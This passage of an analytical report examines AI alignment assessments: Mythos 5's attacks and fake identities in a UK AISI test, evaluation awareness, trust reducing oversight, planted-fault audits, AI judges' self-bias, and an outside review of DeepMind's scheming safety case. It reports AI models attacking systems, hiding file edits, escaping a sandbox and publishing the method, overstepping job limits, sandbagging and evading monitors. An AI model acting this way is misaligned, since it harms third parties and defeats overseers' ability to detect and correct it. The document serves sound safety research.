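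With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25. The model could therefore give the right answer when asked but often failed to act on it during the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding tool as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 made these errors more often than the other models tested. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The researchers saw this as evidence of motivated reasoning, because a model that was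 merely bad at judging evidence should sometimes have erred in the other direction.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also treats the actions as evidence about the model's alignment. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the worst run about as serious as Mythos 5's earlier attack. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better.

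This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the two groups shared and discussed their findings during the work. Blaming the configuration had also suited Anthropic in July, and emphasizing alignment in October could have drawn attention away from the Institute's own decision to connect a hacking exercise to the internet. The Institute guarded against this by admitting in August that it had played a part and by repeating in October that secure test environments were essential.

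### Better training or better recognition of tests

The two organisations differ most on why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic had reported in September that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. The Institute could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or had recognized that they were in an alignment test.

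Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which a model might be tempted to attack an uninvolved party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Claude models. The newer models usually said they had stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the rules. A well-aligned model would give these reasons, but a model that knew what the testers wanted to see might give them too.

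A model that correctly notices its environment is simulated may attack because nobody can be hurt, which would make it look worse than it is. In Anthropic's replication of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

A rough calculation shows how much recognition of alignment tests would have to explain. Suppose that a newer model never attacks when it recognizes such a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If a is the share of runs in which it recognizes the test, its attack rate in the Institute's exercises would be:

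attack rate = 60% × (1 − a)

For test recognition alone to bring the rate down to 0.3%, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs. If it recognized the test less often, something else must have improved too. But it might recognize some tests without saying so in its reasoning, so counting its statements can't show how often it did.

In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. This smaller drop could be fully explained if the latter two models recognized the test in 62.5% of runs. The rates from the two sets of exercises are not directly comparable because the exercises differed in several ways, including that Anthropic's had no permitted solution. But if a model's rate is 0.3% in one simulation and 30% in another, the results do not establish that it would behave safely in real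 use.

Researchers could best separate the explanations by changing a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the model the same. They could tell Mythos 5 that it was in an alignment test. If it then stopped attacking, recognition alone would be enough to produce an improvement like the one in newer models. They could also make the exercises more realistic for Mythos 5.1, or suppress its recognition of tests using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. If its attack rate stayed low, better training would be the more likely explanation. If the rate rose towards 60%, the improvement would have come mostly from recognizing the test. Suppressing recognition could disrupt the model in other ways, so researchers would need to compare the results with those of a similar-sized change unrelated to testing.

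Anthropic could also train two copies of one model, one with the additional alignment exercises and one without, and measure how often each attacks and how often each recognizes a test. If the exercises lowered the attack rate mainly in runs where the model recognized the test, they would have taught it to behave well under observation. Only a developer can easily run this experiment, so outsiders have reason to want the full results.

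### How much Anthropic recognized on its own

Anthropic deserves credit for recognizing the misalignment. It disclosed the first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, withdrew its own interpretation six weeks later, and published the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack. It also reported that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe, which outsiders would have found hard to learn any other way.

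But outsiders also prompted much of the progress. OpenAI's disclosure led to the first search, and preparing material for METR exposed transcripts that the first search had missed. The House members identified the weakness in Anthropic's interpretation a month before the company conceded it. It is unclear how much their letter influenced the company, since its reply already described follow-up experiments it might have run anyway.

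Outside bodies can contribute in this way only if they have access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the Institute to test before release. The Institute did include the model in its October report.

Anthropic attributed its July error to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. Haste accounts for a shallow analysis, but it explains less well why the company stated its conclusion so confidently when its own research gave reason to doubt what models say about themselves. It also doesn't explain why the letter to Congress took a similar position 25 days later. Self-serving judgment could explain both, but so could an ordinary failure of communication. The people who wrote the letter may have relied on the July report without checking it with the researchers, and Perez's reported comment fits that explanation.

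Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. The monitors had flagged possible rewards for cheating in training environments, the sets of tasks on which Anthropic trains models, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers explained away evidence of a problem, but they may have been overloaded rather than biased, because the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

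Researchers could look for bias in developers by checking whether the developers' errors point in one direction, much as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5. They would compare companies' first explanations of many incidents with what later investigations found. If haste were the only problem, some first explanations should prove too harsh on the model. Anthropic's July report and its letter to Congress both erred in the company's favour, but the letter may have repeated the report's mistake, so together they count as little more than one observation.

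## Claude Mythos Preview and the sensitivity of alignment assessments

In April 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, more than three months before it disclosed the first attacks on outside systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, "by a significant margin", and says in the same paragraph that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Its staff had been using early versions widely since February 24.

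### Why the best-aligned model could be the riskiest

Anthropic explains the two statements by comparing the model to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. The first statement is about how often the model misbehaves. The second also depends on how much work people give it and how much harm each failure does. Suppose an old model acts recklessly in two of every million tasks and a new one in one. If staff give the new model five times as many tasks, and its skill and wider access double the damage from each failure, the expected harm is five times as high.

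The broadest evidence for the first statement came from an automated audit. One AI model put Mythos Preview through about 2,300 sessions of simulated situations, and another scored its behaviour on several dozen measures. Deception and cooperation with misuse both fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. In a separate simulation that tempted models to take destructive shortcuts, Mythos Preview took them 0.3% of the time. It also cheated less than earlier models on programming tasks that could not be completed honestly.

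Outside testers reported more mixed results. They never saw the model start sabotaging AI safety research on its own. But when they placed it partway through a task in which it seemed to have already begun such sabotage, an early version continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its written reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Andon Labs, which tests models in a simulated vending-machine business, found an early version more aggressive than its predecessors. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to stop supplying the competitor unless it could dictate the competitor's prices.

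Anthropic also observed a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model, nearly all with early versions. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, stopped everyone's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. Another edited files without permission, then made sure the changes would not appear in the files' history. A third accidentally obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, and reasoned that its own answer should not be too accurate. In a test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed computer and message a researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

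Attempts to conceal rule-breaking occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and Anthropic found no clear cases in the final version of Claude Mythos Preview. That version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes situations.

Anthropic did not know that the early versions posed this much risk when it first gave them to staff. It had run a 24-hour alignment review, its first before internal use, with about a dozen sets of tests. The review found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long, autonomous tasks, and that the most worrying behaviour had emerged only in monitored use.

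Faults as rare as the cover-ups are also easy to miss in ordinary testing. Testers are more likely to catch one if they design situations that provoke it, but they first have to guess what those situations are.

### How trust can reduce checking

The system card says that staff saw "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in Mythos Preview and therefore used it broadly, often giving it more access than earlier models and interacting with it less frequently. Anthropic also notes that capable models tend to choose methods that are less intuitive to the average user, so casual checking becomes harder while people have more reason to skip it.

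This can create a loop in which people who trust a model check it less, find fewer faults, and so trust it more. Suppose the software team's model completes 10,000 tasks a month and commits a serious fault in one of every 1,000. Reviewers recognize every fault in the tasks they check but check fewer tasks each month.

| Month | Faults committed | Share of tasks checked | Faults found, on average |
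|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

To the team, the model seems to be improving, although it has not changed. Dividing the number of faults found by the number of tasks checked would correct the trend but would not recover the lost information. In the third month the team checks only 500 tasks, and it would find no faults in them about 61% of the time.

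Developers can check a reliable model less without being biased, because they could spend that time on something riskier. But they make an error if they then find few problems and treat this as if they had checked as much as before. Developers who believe in a model can therefore become worse at noticing its misalignment, even if they correctly interpret everything they do see.

The system card supports only the first step of the loop, in which trust leads to less human involvement. Automated monitoring partly made up for the lost human attention. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes monitors that covered most of the model's autonomous work inside the company and flagged cases for researchers, who read about 50 a week. But the monitors ran on Opus 4.6, a weaker model. When told in tests to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about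 4–5% of attempts under realistic conditions, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6.

The loop would be especially damaging because Anthropic relies on real use as its main protection against evaluation awareness. Interpretability methods suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main audit. UK AISI reported no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by the model, but could not rule out that the model behaved differently because it recognized the tests. Real use avoids this problem, but it reveals faults only if a person or monitor examines it. If developers examine it less as they come to trust a model, their best evidence gets weaker.

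A check can interrupt the loop only if developers don't relax it as they come to trust the model. A company could review a fixed share of tasks at random, regardless of the model's record. It could also add transcripts with known faults to the review queue and count how many its staff and monitors catch, which would show whether a clean record reflects good behavior or poor checking. Network logs like those that exposed the UK incident also help, as do outside evaluators who can choose which transcripts to see. Anthropic already does some random review. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from the audit, and chose a substantial minority of them by methods that ignored the AI judges' scores. They did not find many important faults that the judges had missed.

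### How much a clean result should reassure

The value of a clean result depends on the assessment's sensitivity. If p is the probability of misalignment before the assessment, s is the sensitivity and f is the rate of false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability of misalignment after a pass:

P(misaligned | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose that 10% of models are misaligned and that an assessment mistakenly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 models, 810 of the 900 sound ones would pass. If the assessment caught 75% of the misaligned ones (a sensitivity of 75%), 25 of those 100 would pass too, so a pass would lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 3%. With a sensitivity of 30%, 70 misaligned models would pass, and the probability would fall only to about 8%.

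Repeating a weak assessment helps only if the second one makes different mistakes. Two independent passes at 30% sensitivity would bring the probability down to about 6%.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised this issue about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. While reading the model's system card, nostalgebraist kept wondering whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same results. They strongly doubted that Opus 4 was such a model, mainly because they gave this a low prior probability, and said that very little of their doubt came from evidence in the card.

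nostalgebraist also argued that a developer weakens its tests by running them throughout training and using the results to guide it. If training continues until the model passes, every released model will have passed, including any that learned only to satisfy the tests. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview partly answers this objection. Apart from its review of behaviour during training, the company says, its assessments did not use the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios it used to train the model. But it did adjust the training several times in response to the incidents. It also drew some audit scenarios from sessions in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had misbehaved, and it acknowledges that a model with equally bad behaviour in other situations would look better on these.

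Anthropic argued in the risk update that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model, meaning one that pursues the same bad aims across most situations. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how reliably the assessment would detect such a model. Redwood also said that current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That may be right, but the argument rests on the prior probability, not on the assessment. If the prior probability were 1%, a pass at 30% sensitivity would lower it only to about 0.8%, so almost all of the reassurance would come from the prior.

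Sensitivity varies with the kind of misalignment, so no single figure can describe it. Anthropic considers its audit better at detecting coherent misalignment than misbehaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic relies more on monitoring real use to catch the latter. METR has also expressed doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's assessments.

### Searching models with planted faults

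Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Anthropic did this in its 2025 auditing game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how one team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model using its behaviour, its internal workings and its training data. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Only the team without access to the training data failed.

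Anthropic has since run further tests on deliberately misaligned models, which its risk update summarizes.

| Planted fault | Who searched, and how | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Human teams with samples of training data | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden objective | Human team without training data | 0 of 1 |
| Odd behaviours set by instructions | AI auditor, no human help | 7 of 10 |
| Subtle misalignment from realistic training | Automated behavioural audit | 4 of 4 |
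| Aim of undermining Anthropic, not trained to hide it | Human working with an AI auditor | 3 of 3 |
| Bugs added only after repeated use with one memory file | Anthropic's alignment audit | 0 of 1 |

Access to training data seems to help a lot, since the data may contain traces of a fault that the model has learned not to show. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 study in which investigators who could only interact with models from the outside failed to identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But only one team in the auditing game lacked the training data, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck.

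The success rates are imprecise for the same reason. A search that finds seven faults out of ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With the other inputs from the Bayes example, a pass would leave the probability of misalignment at about 7% if the sensitivity were at the low end of that range, and about 1% if it were at the high end. Even a search that finds three faults out of three could have a true sensitivity below 40%.

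Some of these tests were also easier than a real assessment. In the test of subtle misalignment, the audit rated each of the four faulty models as less well aligned than a matching model without the planted fault. A developer assessing a new model has no such model to compare it with. A brief human review found highly concerning deception in all four faulty models, but it also found milder problems in all four comparison models, which resulted from how Anthropic had trained them. The test of sabotage gives better evidence on false alarms, since the investigators cleared both of the sound models they examined. All these tests, except possibly the most recent, used models much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the original auditing game was the only one in which Anthropic worked hard to make the fault difficult to discover.

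The audit completely missed only one fault, but this failure is informative because the fault was realistic. The model wrote flawed code only after working in several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never created those conditions. Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal the behaviour. The company's monitoring of real use does detect this fault, and its checks on training data flag the data that produced it. This supports using several methods, since passing the audit is, by itself, weak evidence that a model has no faults that take several sessions to appear.

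Mythos 5 later provided an unplanned test of Anthropic's alignment assessments. Before releasing it, Anthropic found its behaviour in alignment tests roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Those results gave no warning that Mythos 5 would later attack outside systems. A single miss can't show how often such assessments fail, but this one involved a model that Anthropic had trained in the ordinary way and believed was sound. Deliberately planting a fault in a model can't fully reproduce that situation.

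### Models as judges of themselves

Claude models assigned most of the audit's scores. Anthropic normally uses an earlier model as investigator and judge, to reduce the risk that a model will grade itself favourably. But it found Mythos Preview much better at provoking bad behaviour, so it ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 in both roles and once with Mythos Preview investigating and judging itself. The overall comparisons between models were the same in both runs, and Anthropic saw no sign of favouritism.

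That is somewhat reassuring, but two Claude models could share a bias. A smaller comparison, which averaged scores from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judges, also placed an early version of Mythos Preview at or near the top on safety measures. This is better evidence that the result did not come from a bias shared by Claude models.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) gives a reason to worry about such favouritism. The researchers put about 20,000 queries to four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one task, each model matched its own name or a rival's to words such as "love" and "failure". On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o favoured itself 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. When the researchers reached the model through OpenAI's programming interface, where it seemed not to know which model it was, the preference disappeared.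 It returned when they told the model that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was a rival.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, each linked to one model or another. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences were often small. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a medical chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot 5.12. Some effect sizes in the word task exceed d = 20 because a model asked the same question repeatedly gives nearly the same answer, which makes the standard deviation tiny. They are therefore not comparable with effect sizes from experiments on people.

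Anthropic ran a similar test. It showed models the same transcripts of an AI system at work, some including unacceptable actions, and attributed them sometimes to Claude and sometimes to another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts attributed to Claude. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured those transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

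Labels may be the wrong thing to test, however. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models and found that telling a model who had written something made little difference. The bias was much stronger when a model judged an action it had just taken in the same conversation. When models rated code in a fresh conversation, a randomly chosen working piece got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model gave the rating in the same response as the code, and to 92% when it gave the rating one turn later.

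The ratings rose most for faulty code, where an accurate warning matters most. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared to be their own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after leaking them itself. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

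These results cast less doubt on Anthropic's audit than on safeguards that ask a model, in the middle of a task, whether its last step was safe. The audit's judge reads a finished transcript in a separate conversation, which resembles the condition in which Khullar and colleagues found accurate ratings. A developer could overestimate a mid-task safeguard by testing it on another model's actions, because the bias is weaker there.

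A Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments would have another possible source of bias, because it would be judging its developer as well as its own family of models. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini also favored the companies behind the identities they were given. Anthropic's audit found less self-serving bias in Mythos Preview than in any earlier model, but the remaining bias was mostly an occasional reluctance to criticize Anthropic or act against its interests. Anthropic considers this tendency weak and unlikely to seriously bias the model's reasoning. Anthropic's test with labelled transcripts can't show whether the tendency would affect a review of its risk assessments, because grading an AI system's actions is different from finding gaps in an argument by one's own developer.

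An unbiased reviewer could still miss those gaps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. A judgment that the tests covered enough situations is much harder to check than a sum in a risk assessment. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview went wrong on that kind of judgment even though people were in charge.

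## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A developer can make a judgment such as "our tests covered enough situations" easier to check by writing out the reasoning that depends on it. A safety case does this. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), examined one that Google DeepMind had written for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their review shows which doubts the developer had already noticed and which it had missed. (Stephen Barrett also led the 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases.)

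### Claims, arguments and evidence

The 2025 paper by Barrett and colleagues describes a standard way to build a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, evidence is the data that supports them, and arguments are the inferences that connect the evidence to the claims. Whoever writes the case starts with a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly.

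The software team might claim that customers can rely on its model's progress reports, because the model rarely alters its checks and monitoring catches it when it does. The 200 test tasks are evidence of how often the model alters its checks. But they support the claim only if they resemble customers' work, so a good safety case also states and defends this assumption.

A defeater can undermine any of the three parts. Customers' logs containing many altered checks would directly contradict the claim. Proof that the team had reclassified one of the four transcripts without good reason would discredit the evidence. The inference fails if customers' tasks are much longer than the test tasks, because even an accurate count of failures in the tests is then a poor guide to real use.

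People who write a safety case have to show that a system is safe, which exposes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support a conclusion already reached. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarizes this criticism, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made most prominently. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research that suggests producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. A clear structure doesn't prevent the bias, because the software team could support every claim with evidence and still never ask about longer tasks.

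The best-known warning about safety cases is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry (2009), quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which had turned the work into a paperwork exercise (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The project even had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The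 Nimrod Review*.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming. They argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight. The other is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the relevant details of its own deployment. The argument has this form:

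Severe harm requires stealth AND situational awareness.
The model lacks sufficient stealth OR sufficient situational awareness.
Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm.

This kind of argument doesn't depend on the model having good aims, so it should appeal to anyone worried about developers' faith in their own models. A team could be completely wrong about Gemini's aims and still be right that it can't do much damage. But the team still has to judge what abilities a model would need to cause harm and whether its tests measure them, and bias can affect both judgments.

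DeepMind set the bar for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. For situational awareness, it set the bar at a "basic" level.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the tests. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, but it must do so without an overseer noticing. In some awareness challenges, the model has to realize that a settings file is limiting what it can do. It might need to turn off a swear word filter before it can write an angry email.

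Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded in 50 attempts at eight of the 11 awareness challenges. Its best success rate on the other three was 42%, on a challenge that required it to give itself access to more tools. It did poorly on three of the five stealth challenges but succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, which was similar to human performance. DeepMind concluded that the model could not seriously undermine human control. An outside group that tested an early version found it about as capable of scheming as other models, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm.

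### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them. To avoid influencing one another, the reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the problems the reviewers later worked out in detail, which suggests that even a short outside review can be useful.

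The reviewers had trouble establishing exactly what DeepMind was claiming. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but most of the text discussed only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and in a separate paper it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run services that billions of people use.

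The premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm had little support. DeepMind's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" for it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

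CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but because they were accidents, they don't show that someone could deliberately cause such damage without being caught. Still, a saboteur who could make a harmful change look like an honest mistake might not need exceptional stealth. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost billions in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorized positions. This case is closer to scheming because the concealment was deliberate, and it deserved more attention than they gave it.

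Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They rated the support on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth tests | Awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs poorly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
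| The model lacks that ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The reviewers thought numerical ratings would be too subjective. They rated the support for the claims about real use as weak because a test result, like a clean alignment assessment, is little evidence of safety if a dangerous model would often produce it too. A model could fail these stealth tests and still be stealthy in real use if much of its stealth came from tools and other software that the tests left out.

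The awareness tests were also less varied than they seemed. Nine of the 11 required the model to notice that it had to change a settings file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found two of the stealth tests informative, one that required the model to cover its tracks and another that required it to evade an automated monitor. Gemini did about as well as people on two of the stealth tests, and those results counted weakly against DeepMind's claim.

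The reviewers listed 20 defeaters and said DeepMind had already noted ten of them. DeepMind had acknowledged, for example, that companies might oversee AI less closely than people because it is cheaper, that its human comparison scores were few and noisy, and that a model might deliberately underperform on the tests. Several of the other ten concerned how a model on its own differs from a deployed one, which can get much of the awareness it lacks from instructions, stored memory and broad access.

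DeepMind had therefore recognized many of the problems but still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind may have found evidence against its conclusion and explained it away. But Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the tests, so DeepMind may instead have made a reasonable judgment that it did not fully write down. The reviewers tried to show only that DeepMind had not ruled out severe harm, not that the model would cause it.

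### How small doubts add up

Even a case with no obvious weak point can leave considerable doubt if it has many steps. Barrett and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with part of a safety case about cyberattacks. It argued that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, all of which had to be true. If they are independent and each has probability p, the probability that all of them are true is:

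P(all seven) = p⁷

Reaching 95% overall requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each, the overall figure falls to 70%.

The same arithmetic shows how a slight bias can matter. Suppose the evidence justifies 97% confidence in each component, but a hopeful author sincerely puts it at 99.3%. Nobody is likely to notice a difference of about two percentage points in any one judgment. But the author will report 95% confidence in the conclusion when the evidence supports only 81%.

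DeepMind's argument is less fragile in one respect, because it needs only one of the two abilities to be missing. If there were an 80% chance that Gemini lacked sufficient stealth and an independent 80% chance that it lacked sufficient awareness, there would be a 96% chance that it lacked at least one. But if the chance that severe harm requires both were only 70%, the argument would have a 67% chance of being sound. Perfect tests could raise that only to 70%, so further testing would matter less than resolving doubts about the premise. The two abilities are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that deliberately underperformed could invalidate both sets of tests at once.

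These figures are not reliable estimates of safety. Every extra step in the argument lowers the result, even if the author added it to make the reasoning clearer. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the method, recommend using the numbers to compare arguments rather than to decide whether a system is safe enough. Barrett and colleagues cite a survey of 19 safety practitioners in which only one had a positive view of such calculations.

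### Reviewers who look for danger

The reviewers deliberately tried to show that Gemini was unsafe to deploy. They were following Leveson's advice to counter the bias of a safety case's authors by arguing for the opposite conclusion. This approach biases the reviewers too, and nobody has measured how often it leads them to raise false alarms about sound cases.

The reviewers' standards also made a negative verdict likely. They held that a finished safety case should have no unresolved defeaters, and that behavioural tests alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Any developer relying mainly on such tests would have failed, however carefully it had designed them. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, had helped create the method they applied.

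Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues answer that their approach is a powerful way to counter confirmation bias among the people who write a safety case, and that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. They also praise DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and rate some of the evidence as moderate, which reviewers determined to reject everything probably would not have done. To make criticism easier to give and accept, they recommend that any safety case supporting a deployment decision list the company as its author instead of named employees.

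### Did the safety case support a release?

The reviewers could not determine whether the safety case had served as a research paper or as support for a release decision. They say they applied the standards appropriate to a release, which would be unfair if it was only a research paper. In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much of that risk was acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still used the word "exploratory" that November.

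But the document Google published to describe Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case, and *Gemini 2.5* used the test results as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low. Readers could easily have taken this as a reason to trust the model, even if DeepMind's executives never relied on the full argument.

The reviewers found no systematic record of hazards and no description of how oversight worked in practice, but they acknowledge that DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports than these reviewers had with DeepMind.

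The review also came too late to affect the original decision. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover immediate successors for about four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the case. One round of review took three months, so a developer wanting outside criticism before a release would have to involve reviewers while it was still building the model.

### Does outside review improve decisions?

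The reviewers conclude that their work shows the value of outside review, but it shows most clearly that review can find problems. They had no comparison group and don't report that DeepMind changed a decision because of their findings. A few changes at DeepMind fit their concerns. DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 includes stealth and situational awareness as a formally tracked capability level, and DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. But the new framework came out ten days before the review, and DeepMind already knew that models might underperform on purpose.

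Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that older industries, too, have largely not answered whether safety cases are effective and worth their cost, and they consider confirmation bias a credible objection to them. The evidence that review helps is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues describe outside reviewers who discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. In *Safety Cases*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant recalls seeing unsafe designs corrected only during reviews of the safety analysis, never during the original analysis.

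Researchers could test the value of review using safety cases for some models they know are sound and others in which they have planted a fault. Managers would decide whether to release each model after reading the safety case alone, the case with a critique by reviewers told to argue that the model is dangerous, or the case with a report by reviewers told only to be accurate. Leveson's advice would have good support if managers who read the critiques blocked more of the faulty models than those who read the neutral reports, without also blocking more of the sound ones.

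## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

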